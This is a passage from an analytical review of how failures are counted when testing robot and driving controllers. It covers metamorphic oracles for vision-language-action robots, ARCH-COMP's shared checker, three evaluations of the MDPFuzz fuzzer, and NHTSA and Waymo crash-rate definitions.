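| Move near | the object is within 5 centimetres of a second object |
| Put on | the object rests stably on the second object |
| Put in | the object is completely inside the second object |

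Goal checks are precise, but someone has to write one for every kind of instruction, and people can phrase the same request in many ways. The checks also ignore how the robot did the task, so a robot told to pick up an apple passes if it does so, even if it knocks over a glass on the way.

### Five relations between paths

The other oracle compares the path of the robot's gripper in an original run with its path after a small change to the test. Valle and colleagues used five metamorphic relations:

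| Change to the test | Expected effect on the path |
|---|---|
| A synonym replaces the verb ("grab the apple") | Almost none |
| An extra object appears, away from the target | Almost none |
| The light becomes brighter or darker | Almost none |
| The instruction becomes negative ("don't pick the apple") | A clear change |
| The target object moves | A change in proportion to the move |

They measured the difference between two paths with the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never backwards, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them both reach the end. The leash has to be long enough for the moment when they are farthest apart, so one brief swing of 15 centimetres gives the same distance as a path that is 15 centimetres off all the way.

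For the first three relations, the run passes if

d(original path, new path) ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance. The negative instruction reverses the inequality, since the robot should now do something different. If the target moves by a distance m, the path has to change by at least αm and at most βm, where α and β are numbers that the testers choose.

Valle and colleagues started from 1,864 tests that had passed the goal check. They left out tests that had already failed, since these could have inflated the number of failures found by the relations. They then applied each of the five changes to every original test, producing 9,320 new tests, and judged all the new runs with both oracles.

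This choice affects comparisons between the five controllers. The controller EO-1 supplied 728 of the original tests and OpenVLA supplied 116, so EO-1 was run on more than six times as many new tests. It could easily have the most failures just because it had passed the most tests at the start. Comparing failure rates would be fairer.

### The same runs at three tolerances

Valle and colleagues counted failures at tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres. If an extra object shifts the path by 0.15 metres, for example, the run fails at a tolerance of 0.1 metres but passes at 0.2 and 0.3.

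| Tolerance | Only the goal check fails | Only the relation fails | Both fail | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 7,822 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 6,286 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 5,177 |

(The paper prints 882 as 8882, but only 882 fits the total.)

The goal check doesn't use the tolerance, so it should fail the same number of runs in each row. Adding the first and third columns gives 640 + 3,655 = 4,295 at the strictest tolerance, and the other two rows also give 4,295. The number of relation violations falls from 3,527 + 3,655 = 7,182 to 4,510 and then to 2,300, a drop of more than two thirds, even though the robots did the same thing in every row.

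The tolerance also determines which oracle appears to find more failures. The relations flag more runs than the goal check at 0.1 and 0.2 metres, but about half as many as the goal check at 0.3 metres.

These counts depend largely on how the researchers chose the tolerances. They used preliminary results to pick values near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances. If every relation only required a distance below the tolerance, about 80%, 50% and 20% of the runs would violate it. The actual shares were 77%, 48% and 25%. The total number of violations therefore provides little information about how good the controllers are. Differences between controllers or between relations at the same tolerance are more informative.

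(For the negative instruction, a larger δ should produce more violations, because the path has to change more. Valle and colleagues instead report fewer violations of every relation at the medium level than at the strict one. They may have used the three values in reverse order for this relation.)

### What each oracle missed

The two oracles agree slightly more often than they would by chance. At the strictest tolerance, 51% of the runs that broke a relation failed the goal check, compared with 30% of the runs that kept it. At the loosest tolerance, the figures were 62% and 41%.

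Two experts watched recordings of 192 failures, half from each oracle, and described what had gone wrong. The goal check mainly flagged unfinished tasks and actions in the wrong order, such as a robot that didn't lift the object high enough or never let go of it. It often passed runs with an unstable grip, a minor collision or a needlessly long path, because the object still ended up in the right place. The relations flagged many of these problems, along with shaky movements and abrupt corrections.

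The relations missed unfinished tasks when the arm moved much as before. At a tolerance of 0.3 metres, they missed 2,877 of the 4,295 failures the goal check found, or 67%. At 0.1 metres, they missed 15%. The relations compare only the gripper's movement, so they can't detect whether it is holding anything. For example, if the fingers close too early, the arm can still follow almost the same path while the apple stays on the table.

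A relation violation is also weaker evidence of a fault than a failed goal check. Valle and colleagues describe violations as potential faults, because a robot can take a different path and still do the task well. For instance, the relation that added an object had the most violations in most cases, but the object was only 10 centimetres from the target, so swinging wider to avoid it might be sensible.

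The experts' descriptions don't settle how many violations were real faults, because the experts were asked to explain why each run had failed, and the paper doesn't report how many runs they considered acceptable. The paper also acknowledges that chance can change the path. As with the household robots that took detours, running each unchanged test twice would show how much of the difference is due to chance. It would also show how often a robot that passed the goal check fails it on a second attempt.

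The goal check may also have raised false alarms. If the instruction is "don't pick the apple", a robot that obeys will leave the apple where it is and fail the ordinary goal check. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers reversed the check for these tests. There were 1,864 of them, so reversing it or not could make a large difference to the figure of 4,295.

### Levels and rankings

Changing the tolerance in this study mostly raised or lowered the counts, but it also changed some rankings. Among the 20 combinations of five controllers and four tasks, the extra object caused the highest violation rate in 18 at the strictest tolerance and in 14 at the loosest. In several of the other cases, the negative instruction caused the most violations.

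Testers can check whether a threshold affects a ranking if they save a measurement as well as a verdict for each run. In an invented example, testers make five runs with each of two methods and record the smallest distance to another vehicle, in metres, in each run.

| Method | Smallest distances | Crashes at 0 m | Crashes at 1 m or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0.2, 2.0, 3.0 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.5 | 1 | 4 |

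Method A is better at causing collisions, and method B is better at causing near misses. If A caused more crashes than B at every threshold, readers wouldn't need to agree on which threshold is right. Comparing the methods across thresholds works best for random testing, because with a fuzzer, a different threshold could also have changed the search.

The ranking can also depend on whether testers count violations or measure how severe they are. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared two learned test generators on the driving system InterFuser. Both were trained to make the car break several requirements at once, such as keeping a safe distance and finishing the route on time. One generator combined the rewards for these requirements into a single number with equal weights, while the other kept them separate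 and varied their importance during training.

The two generators were about equally effective in many cases. Where they differed, the one with separate rewards tended to produce more scenarios with violations, and the one with a single reward tended to produce more severe violations. A pass/fail oracle would therefore favour the first, while a severity score would favour the second. An engineer might prefer the first for finding a varied list of problems and the second for learning how badly the car can fail.

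### One checker for every tool

Using one oracle for all methods would have prevented the error in the MORLOT comparison. The yearly ARCH-COMP competition has done something similar since 2021. Its competitors are tools that search simulated machines, including gearboxes, aircraft and some systems with neural-network controllers, for inputs that break a requirement. Before then, each team reported its own successes. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers collected the inputs and reran them through one shared checker.

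One requirement for a car with an automatic gearbox was that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 50 for the first eight seconds. The tools ARIsTEO and FalCAuN each reported violations in 49 of 50 attempts. The checker confirmed all 49 of ARIsTEO's violations and none of FalCAuN's.

FalCAuN searches a simplified model of the machine, in which time and speed take only a limited set of values. An input that breaks the requirement in the simplified model may only come close to breaking it in the full simulation. Ernst and colleagues point out that engineers often want to know about such near misses, because they show that a design has too little margin. FalCAuN's results may be useful, but they don't belong in the same count as ARIsTEO's.

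The checker allowed a small margin of error because results can vary slightly between versions of the simulation software. For a speed limit of 120, it accepted a reported violation if the car came within 1.2 of the limit. The organisers chose these margins themselves and expected to refine them.

A shared checker can also be wrong. This one was part of FalStar, another tool in the competition, and used incorrect time limits for one requirement, carried over from FalStar's earlier experiments. As a result, it at first rejected correct results from other tools. Such a mistake lowers the scores of every team that used the right requirement and can favour the team that made the mistake.

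The competition still prints the reported and confirmed success rates side by side. In Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, one disagreement concerned an engine whose throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. The checker rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs because the angle was exactly 61.2. Khandait and colleagues found that the angles in the original tests had all been slightly smaller and that the results file had rounded them up.

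## Three evaluations of the MDPFuzz testing tool

Even when every tool uses the same oracle, a comparison depends on each tool's code, the budget and the rule for counting crashes. Three studies of the fuzzer MDPFuzz differ on all of these. Pang and colleagues introduced the tool in 2022 and credited much of its success to a novelty score. Mazouni and Gotlieb repeated the experiments in 2024 and found that it usually did better without the score. In July 2026, Kang and colleagues ranked MDPFuzz first of six methods by unique crashes. They probably left out the novelty score.

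### How MDPFuzz chooses its tests

MDPFuzz first spends two hours filling a store with random starting states. It runs the controller twice for each state, once from the state itself and once from a slightly altered copy, and calculates a sensitivity:

E = |r − r′| / ‖Δ‖

Here r and r′ are the total rewards of the two runs, and ‖Δ‖ is the size of the alteration. If an alteration of size 0.5 lowers the reward from 90 to 60, the sensitivity is 60. The tool picks states for mutation in proportion to their sensitivity, so it picks this state three times as often as one with a sensitivity of 20.

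In CARLA, a mutation shifts the positions and angles of all 100 vehicles, and in BipedalWalker it changes the types of ground ahead of the robot. MDPFuzz changes only the start of a run, because a change partway through could create jumps that never happen in a real drive.

As described earlier, MDPFuzz keeps a mutated state if it lowers the reward or leads to an unfamiliar run. The novelty score measures how unfamiliar the run is. Comparing a run with 1,000 earlier ones took Pang and colleagues 54 seconds, so they instead estimate how typical the run is of everything seen so far. Since each state depends only on the one before it, they can write the probability density of a whole run as

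p(s₀, …, s_M) = p(s₀) × the product over t of p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t)

This requires only two estimates, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. Each comes from a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data points as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. The calculation takes 0.25 seconds regardless of the number of previous runs.

A run with a density below 0.01 counts as new. In Pang and colleagues' illustration, a run has a density of 0.008, so it counts as new and the tool updates the two models with it. After the update, similar runs have a density of about 0.048, so they no longer count as new.

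Pang and colleagues tested the score by running MDPFuzz with and without it for 12 hours on each of five controllers. They report far fewer crashes without the score. On ACAS Xu, the aircraft controller, the two versions had found similar numbers of crashes for the first four hours. After that, the version without the score found almost no more and ran out of states to mutate, while the full version found another 37.

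### Bugs in the original code

Mazouni and Gotlieb first tried to reproduce these results with the original program. They found several bugs, discussed them with the program's authors, and then ran it with and without fixes.

The worst bugs affected cooperative navigation, the task in which three agents spread out over landmarks. The program stored a reference to the live simulation instead of a copy of each starting state, so the stored state kept changing during the run and ended up as the final state. The fuzzer was therefore mutating states in which the agents had already collided or finished, and runs from such states tend to be very short.

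A second bug affected the sensitivity calculation, in which the program created the altered copy but then ran the original state again. If only the first bug had been fixed, both runs would have been identical and every sensitivity would have been zero. In BipedalWalker, the check that a mutation changes something was disabled, and about 20% of mutations changed nothing.

The code also differed from the published method. It capped each ratio in the density formula at 1 and updated the mixture models with only a fraction of the states in a run. The original authors defended the partial updates as a compromise between speed and accuracy.

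The most important problem for the claim about novelty was the comparison between versions with and without the novelty score. The code included a version without the score only for BipedalWalker, and that version still calculated the score before ignoring it. When asked about the missing versions, the original authors suggested making them the same way. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the 2022 experiments also used versions made this way. If so, the simpler version spent much of its 12 hours on a calculation it didn't use.

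Mazouni and Gotlieb wrote a version that skips the calculation. After the repairs, it found more crashes than the full tool in three of the four tasks (all but CARLA). In most cases it ran as many tests in less than six hours as the full version ran in 12. It was ahead from the beginning in those three tasks, so speed wasn't its only advantage.

With the stored-state bug left in, the full version won on cooperative navigation, as it had in 2022, which suggests that the original experiments also had the bug. Each result comes from only three runs, but with the code corrected, the results on three of the four tasks are evidence against the novelty score.

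### Seven tasks with 5,000 tests each

Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote MDPFuzz from its published description and added Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi to the original four tasks. They limited each method by number of tests (5,000) instead of by hours. They repeated the experiment five times, or three times for CARLA.

The version without the novelty score found at least as many faults as the full version in all seven tasks. It found 33% more on CARLA and 175% more on ACAS Xu, although its ACAS Xu results varied widely between repeats. None of the 20 combinations of settings tried for the mixture models justified using them.

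Both versions beat random testing on every task except Lunar Lander, where all three methods tied. Each Lunar Lander test varied only the two components of the initial push on the spacecraft, so Mazouni and Gotlieb could map the failures by trying four million evenly spaced pushes. The controller failed in about 0.5% of them, and the failures clustered in certain regions. A fuzzer that mutates promising states should do well when failures cluster, so the tie shows a weakness in MDPFuzz's search.

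The CARLA result is less certain, because the full version had done better there with the repaired original code. Limiting the search by tests instead of hours doesn't explain the reversal, since a limit on tests ignores the time spent computing the novelty score and so should have helped the full version. But the earlier experiment ran for 24 hours, and the novelty score may need a long search to help. Differences between the two programs, or chance, could also explain the reversal.

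### Time budgets and test budgets

Suppose a method finds y crashes per test, the simulator needs t seconds for a run, and the method spends h seconds on its own calculations for each test. With T seconds or n tests available, the expected counts are

time budget: N = T·y / (t + h)

test budget: N = n·y

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, describe the same trade-off for ordinary programs, where a random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test takes c units. By the first formula, a guided method that takes c times as long per test as random testing must find more than c times as many crashes per test to find more crashes in the same time.

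A time budget accounts for all the overhead a user would face, but it makes the crash count depend on the computer and the quality of the code. Pang and colleagues found 124 crashes in 12 hours on BipedalWalker, and Kang and colleagues' MDPFuzz found 11,945 in the same time, 96 times as many. Both teams tested public controllers trained with the same algorithm. Most of the difference came from speed, since Kang and colleagues ran 359,301 tests and Pang and colleagues ran about 6,600. The share of tests that crashed rose only from 1.9% to 3.3%.

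A test budget removes this dependence on speed and shows how well a method picks its tests. However, it ignores the time spent choosing them, so it would favour a method that picks good tests even if each took an hour to choose. This matters more when the simulator is fast. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, random testing took about 18 seconds per test in CARLA, so another quarter of a second would hardly affect the count. On BipedalWalker it took about a tenth of a second, so the same delay would more than triple the time per test.

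### The version in the 2026 benchmark

Kang and colleagues give the 2024 finding that simpler search often does better as their reason for using the "updated version" of MDPFuzz. They don't say whether this version calculates the novelty score. The software that Mazouni and Gotlieb released could be used either way. *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, its page on PyPI (the main index of Python packages), lists fuzzing with the mixture models, fuzzing without them, and random testing.

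The speed of the tests suggests that the novelty score was turned off. On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz ran 81% as many tests as random testing did in the same 12 hours. In the 2024 study, the score more than doubled the running time on this task, so with it on, MDPFuzz should have run fewer than half as many tests as random testing. MDPFuzz also completed a test every 0.12 seconds, whereas Pang and colleagues needed 0.25 seconds for the score alone.

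This is an inference, since a faster program could also calculate the score in less time. But it fits Kang and colleagues' reason for choosing the updated version and their explanation that MDPFuzz did well because it needs so little calculation. If the inference is right, the tool's first place in 2026 is evidence for mutating sensitive, low-reward states but not for using the novelty score.

### BipedalWalker by three measures

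The benchmark ran each of six methods for 12 hours in each of three environments, MountainCar, BipedalWalker and CARLA, and repeated every experiment five times. It used the crash conditions described earlier and counted a crash only if a second controller passed the same test.

Besides random testing and MDPFuzz, the methods were:

- **CureFuzz**, which favours states that a small neural network has not yet learned to recognise.
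- **G-Model**, which learns what normal tests look like and generates unusual ones.
- **SeqDivFuzz**, which cuts a run short if it resembles earlier runs.
- **QDFuzz**, which looks for failures that differ in behaviour.

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) presents an early form of QDFuzz. The method describes each run by what the controller did. One variant divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the lowest-reward test in each cell, so it compares a new test only with tests that led to similar behaviour.

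Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting state or the trajectory differs. They also cluster the trajectories and count the clusters, which they call output diversity. On BipedalWalker, the averages were:

| Method | Tests run | Unique crashes | Unique crashes per test | Output clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.32% | 13.0 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.81% | 15.8 |
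| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.56% | 16.4 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.04% | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.14% | 2.0 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.32% | 2.0 |

MDPFuzz found the most unique crashes, 49% more than random testing. QDFuzz found the most crashes per test. It also had the most output clusters, but it averaged only 0.6 more than random testing, and both averages have a standard deviation of more than two. Random testing ranked third by crashes per test but had more output clusters than MDPFuzz.

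The first two measures disagree because of the time budget. QDFuzz found 1.7 times as many crashes per test as MDPFuzz, but each of its tests took 2.7 times as long. With a budget of 100,000 tests and the same crash rates, QDFuzz would find about 5,560 crashes, MDPFuzz 3,320 and random testing 1,810. Mazouni and colleagues reported that their method found more diverse faults without needing more tests, which is compatible with it taking much more time.

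MDPFuzz could also lose first place to QDFuzz if BipedalWalker ran more slowly. Under the 12-hour limit, the two would tie if the simulation took 0.28 seconds instead of a tenth of a second, and QDFuzz would win if it took longer. These estimates assume that random testing's tenth of a second is all simulation and that the other two methods spend the rest of their time on their own calculations.

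### What the uniqueness rule removes

Kang and colleagues defend their uniqueness rule with the example of a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions. The car may have misjudged the situation in one run and reacted too slowly in the other. But the rule also counts two crashes if the car made the same mistake both times.

Their figures suggest that the rule removes few crashes, although they don't draw this conclusion. The BipedalWalker controller had failed 1.6% of 1,000 random tests beforehand. Random testing then produced a valid, unique crash in 1.81% of its tests. If the rule had merged many crashes, the second rate would be well below the first. The rates are also close on MountainCar, at 1.1% and 0.91%.

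The 1.6% comes from only 16 failures, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%. Even then, about 70% of the failures would have passed both the uniqueness rule and the validity check. A count of "unique crashes" under this rule is therefore close to a count of failed tests.

In MountainCar, such a count may be a poor measure of how many different kinds of failure were found. The fuzzers changed only the car's starting position, and random testing found 5,731 unique crashes. The trajectories formed two clusters, as they did for all the other methods. Two is probably the lowest possible score, because Kang and colleagues choose the number of clusters with a measure that compares clusters and so needs at least two. A score of 2.0 could therefore mean two kinds of crash or no clear division.

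The clusters do seem to reflect real differences between failures on BipedalWalker. Kang and colleagues examined examples from two clusters. In one, the robot lost its footing at low speed and fell forward, while in the other it failed to recover its support and fell backward.

Kang and colleagues also report that different methods found crashes from almost entirely different starting states, and conclude that the methods complement each other. This evidence is weak without a baseline, because two sessions of random testing would probably also find crashes from mostly different starting states. Comparing two such sessions would show how much overlap to expect from a single method.

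### A count of exactly 1,000

CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 unique crashes on BipedalWalker in each of five repeats, and the experiment began with exactly 1,000 starting states. A search with random mutations is unlikely to reach the same total five times by chance. The match suggests that the program drops each starting state after it yields one crash, which would limit the total to 1,000.

This is another inference. Kang and colleagues don't comment on the match, but they report that CureFuzz discards states aggressively and ran out of them within eight hours on this task. The version of CureFuzz that He and colleagues describe only adds states to its store, so the limit probably comes from the code or from how the benchmark used it. CureFuzz also stopped early on MountainCar, but there it found 1,045 crashes from 10,000 starting states, well short of one per state.

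If the ceiling is real, the count of 1,000 crashes reflects the size of the initial store, and more starting states would have produced a higher count. The ranking on BipedalWalker would then be weak evidence of how well CureFuzz searches.

In 12-hour experiments on the same task, He and colleagues had found the opposite ranking, with 658 crashes for CureFuzz and 126 for MDPFuzz. The two studies probably ran different versions of MDPFuzz, and He and colleagues filled the store for two hours instead of starting from a fixed 1,000 states. Either difference could change the result greatly, so we can't tell from these studies which idea is better.

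### The CARLA ranking

In CARLA, the order by unique crashes is almost the reverse of the order by output clusters:

| Method | Unique crashes | Unique crashes per test | Output clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 291 | 15.19% | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 195 | 9.02% | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 188 | 7.92% | 10.4 |
| Random testing | 157 | 6.61% | 6.2 |
| CureFuzz | 140 | 6.33% | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 77 | 3.81% | 8.4 |

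MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but they fell into the fewest clusters. SeqDivFuzz found about a quarter as many crashes but four times as many clusters. An engineer who wants different failures would get more from SeqDivFuzz here, if the clusters correspond to real differences in behaviour.

The CARLA counts are also less certain than those for BipedalWalker. MDPFuzz's count had a standard deviation of about 160 crashes across the five repeats, compared with 7 for random testing. Kang and colleagues report a statistically significant lead for MDPFuzz, but they give each method a single rank across all three environments, so the result doesn't establish a lead in CARLA alone.

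Kang and colleagues also measure input diversity by clustering the starting states that trigger crashes. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz has 8.0 clusters and every other method has 2.0. (The paper's text presents the 8.0 as output diversity, but its table lists it under inputs.) SeqDivFuzz's crashes thus began in varied terrain but formed only two clusters of behaviour, while QDFuzz's crashes formed two clusters of terrain and 16.4 of behaviour.

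### Retraining on the crashes

A crash count matters less if the crashes help engineers improve the controller. Pang and colleagues labelled the right actions by hand for crashes that MDPFuzz had found, then retrained the ACAS Xu controller on them. When they ran MDPFuzz again, it found 29 crashes, down from 139. The average reward from 3,000 ordinary starting states stayed the same. This is encouraging, but they used MDPFuzz for both the training examples and the testing, so a different search might still have found many crashes.

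Kang and colleagues tested for this on BipedalWalker. They retrained the controller separately on each method's crashes, then spent 12 hours testing each retrained controller with every method. Each training set had 10,000 steps from failed runs and 90,000 from normal ones, so a method that had found more crashes didn't supply more training data.

The next table shows how the number of crashes changed for three of the testing methods. The last column gives the number of failures in a fixed set of 1,000 random tests. The original controller failed 16 of these tests.

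| Crashes used for retraining | Change with random testing | Change with MDPFuzz | Change with QDFuzz | Failures in 1,000 fixed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −51.2% | 26 |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −59.3% | 13 |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | −57.7% | 17 |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | +2.9% | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −79.5% | 16 |
| QDFuzz | +15.1% | +30.7% | −41.5% | 19 |

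When the same method supplied the crashes for retraining and did the testing, QDFuzz's crash count fell the most, by 41.5%. But it fell further after retraining on crashes from four of the other methods, so QDFuzz's count seems easy to lower on this task. After retraining on QDFuzz's own crashes, random testing and MDPFuzz both found more crashes than before.

Retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes gave the most consistent results. It reduced the crash count for all six testing methods, by between 2.0% and 79.5%, although SeqDivFuzz had found only 85 crashes before retraining. Kang and colleagues suggest that these crashes were more useful because SeqDivFuzz removes redundant ones. This is plausible, but CureFuzz also aims for varied crashes, and retraining on its crashes made the controller perform worse under random testing.

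CureFuzz's own crash count was 804 before retraining and stayed between 785 and 804 afterwards, whichever method supplied the crashes for retraining. Random testing's count ranged from 3,629 to 6,502 over the same controllers. If CureFuzz's count has a ceiling, it could stay near that ceiling even when the controller changes substantially.

The baseline for these results is a problem because the methods found far fewer crashes before retraining than in the main experiment, although Kang and colleagues describe 12 hours of testing in both. Random testing found 4,399 instead of 8,026, and QDFuzz found 2,418 instead of 7,330. The paper doesn't explain the difference. For QDFuzz, this 67% drop is larger than the improvement from retraining on the crashes it found.

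The 12-hour time budget adds another uncertainty. A robot that stays upright takes longer to test than one that falls early, so a better controller may go through fewer tests. Its crash count would then drop by more than its failure rate. Kang and colleagues don't report how many tests each method ran after retraining, so readers can't correct for this.

The 1,000 fixed tests avoid both problems but are too few to show clearly whether retraining helped. After retraining on G-Model's crashes, failures fell from 16 to 13, even though 12 hours of random testing found 27.6% more crashes than before. With so few failures, the drop could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1.6% to 1.3% would take about 25,000 random tests of each controller, or about 40 minutes at the speed of random testing in the main experiment.

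## Crash definitions for driverless cars on public roads

In the United States, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, sets a rule for reporting driverless car crashes on public roads, the 2021 Standing General Order. Researchers then choose which of the reported crashes to count and which crashes of human-driven cars to compare them with.

### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company must consider a crash for reporting if it happened on a public road and the automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the end of the crash. The 30-second window also covers crashes in which a safety driver took over just before the impact.

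Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, a driverless car can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it swerves and another driver hits a pole to avoid it. But the order doesn't count an incident as a crash unless something gets hit, even if a driverless car drives into an emergency scene or blocks an ambulance. NHTSA warned developers about such incidents in a July 2026 letter, quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

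Companies have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if any vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag deploys, or if a vehicle needs towing. For less serious crashes, they have until the middle of the following month.

### The 2025 change of threshold

Before 16 June 2025, companies had to report any crash of a driverless car that caused property damage, however small. The third amendment changed this for crashes that don't meet any of the five-day conditions:

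| Crash | Before | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Damage above $1,000 | Report | Report |
| Damage up to $1,000, and the driverless car hit another vehicle or an object | Report | Report |
| Damage up to $1,000, and no other vehicle was involved | Report | Report |
| Damage up to $1,000, and another vehicle hit the driverless car | Report | No report |

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has 100 crashes a month. In 20 of them the driverless car hits something, and in the other 80 another vehicle hits it. If half of those 80 cause damage of $1,000 or less and no longer have to be reported, the number of reports falls from 100 to 60, and the share in which the driverless car hit something rises from 20% to 33%. A reader of the monthly figures might conclude that the cars were crashing less but driving more aggressively, although their driving had not changed.

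Waymo (2025), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, stopped comparing its total number of damage and injury crashes with a human benchmark because no data on human drivers follow the same lopsided rule. Waymo expects its figures for police-reported crashes, injuries and airbag deployments to be unaffected, because those crashes still meet the reporting thresholds.

The amendment also means that one report per crash is usually enough, whereas previously a carmaker and its subsidiary might both report the same crash. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found only 977 separate incidents among 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024, so counting records would have overstated the total by 73%.

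NHTSA has not changed the thresholds since. Its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) says the agency decided to keep the order unchanged after considering 14 public comments. The agency expects about 5,425 reports a year of crashes involving automated driving systems.

### California's two kinds of report

According to Teoh and colleagues, California has since 2014 required companies that test driverless cars to file a form called OL 316 for any crash that causes death, injury or property damage of any amount. If another car taps a waiting driverless car and leaves a $200 scratch, the crash counts under California's rule but no longer under the federal one.

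California's disengagement reports count the times when the automated system fails or a test driver takes over for safety. Most disengagements don't involve a crash. A company that tells its drivers to take over early will also report more disengagements than one that tells its drivers to wait, even if the two systems drive equally well.

### One fleet, several crash rates

Teoh and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research organisation. They read the companies' description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. After they removed crashes on private property, crashes under manual driving and incidents that weren't crashes, 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars remained. They judged 64 of these definitely or possibly reportable, and 14 of the 64 involved a known injury.

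Waymo's cars drove 49.957 million miles without a human driver in the same period, so the rate for all 372 crashes is

372 / 49.957 = 7.45 per million miles

and the rate for the 64 reportable crashes is

64 / 49.957 = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. By the same definition, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often. Comparing the human rate with Waymo's figure of 7.45, which uses a different definition, would make the cars appear to crash 84% more often.

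| Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported to NHTSA | 7.45 | No matching figure | – |
| Police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |

The middle row depends on the researchers' judgement. They were sure about only 25 of the 64 crashes and labelled the other 39 "maybe". Counting only the 25 would give a rate of 0.50, which is 88% below the human rate. They included the "maybe" crashes to avoid understating Waymo's crash rate.

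Teoh and colleagues also checked their labels against mentions of police involvement in all companies' reports. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes labelled reportable, 42% of those labelled maybe and 16% of the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that their count is, if anything, too high. However, the last group is so large that the percentages add up to about 180 crashes with police involvement, compared with the 159 counted as reportable. Police involvement doesn't always lead to a police report, but even if the count were too low by this much, Waymo's rate would be about 1.45, still 64% below the human rate.

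### Waymo's own comparison

The latest peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own staff. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, covered 56.7 million miles. They divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo applies the same methods to newer data on its safety website. The current figures, which Waymo (2026) announced in September, cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026:

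| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| An airbag deploys in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The website no longer shows two broader levels: police-reported crashes and any contact that causes damage. Many contacts are very light. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour.

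The figures for serious injuries depend on very few crashes. The rates imply three for Waymo, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. By the usual formula for rare events, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. If the human benchmark is exact, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare them separately. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, so one or two more or fewer would change its fatal crash rate a lot.

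Whether a crash counts as an injury crash depends on which injuries are included. In one case, the rider of a small motorbike fell off and the bike slid into a Waymo car. The report to NHTSA listed no injuries, because the contact with the car hadn't hurt the rider. Waymo still counts it as an injury crash, because a police database would record the most severe injury in the whole sequence.

Waymo leaves out reported crashes in which its car touched nothing or was legally parked. Police databases don't count such vehicles either, so these exclusions make Waymo's crash rates more comparable with rates based on police data. But Waymo's rates then omit any crash that its car caused without contact.

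Waymo's advantage tends to be larger for more serious crashes. In an earlier peer-reviewed paper covering 7.1 million miles, its researchers found a 55% reduction in police-reported crashes and an 80% reduction in injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found reductions of 68% and 81%. Driverless cars may really be better at avoiding serious crashes than minor ones, but people are also more likely to leave minor crashes unreported, which makes human drivers look better in comparisons of less serious crashes.

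### Human crashes that nobody reported

If a share u of human crashes goes unreported, the true rate is

true rate = reported rate / (1 − u)

NHTSA estimates that u is about 32% for injury crashes. Waymo's any-injury benchmark corrects for this by multiplying the human rate by 1.47. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

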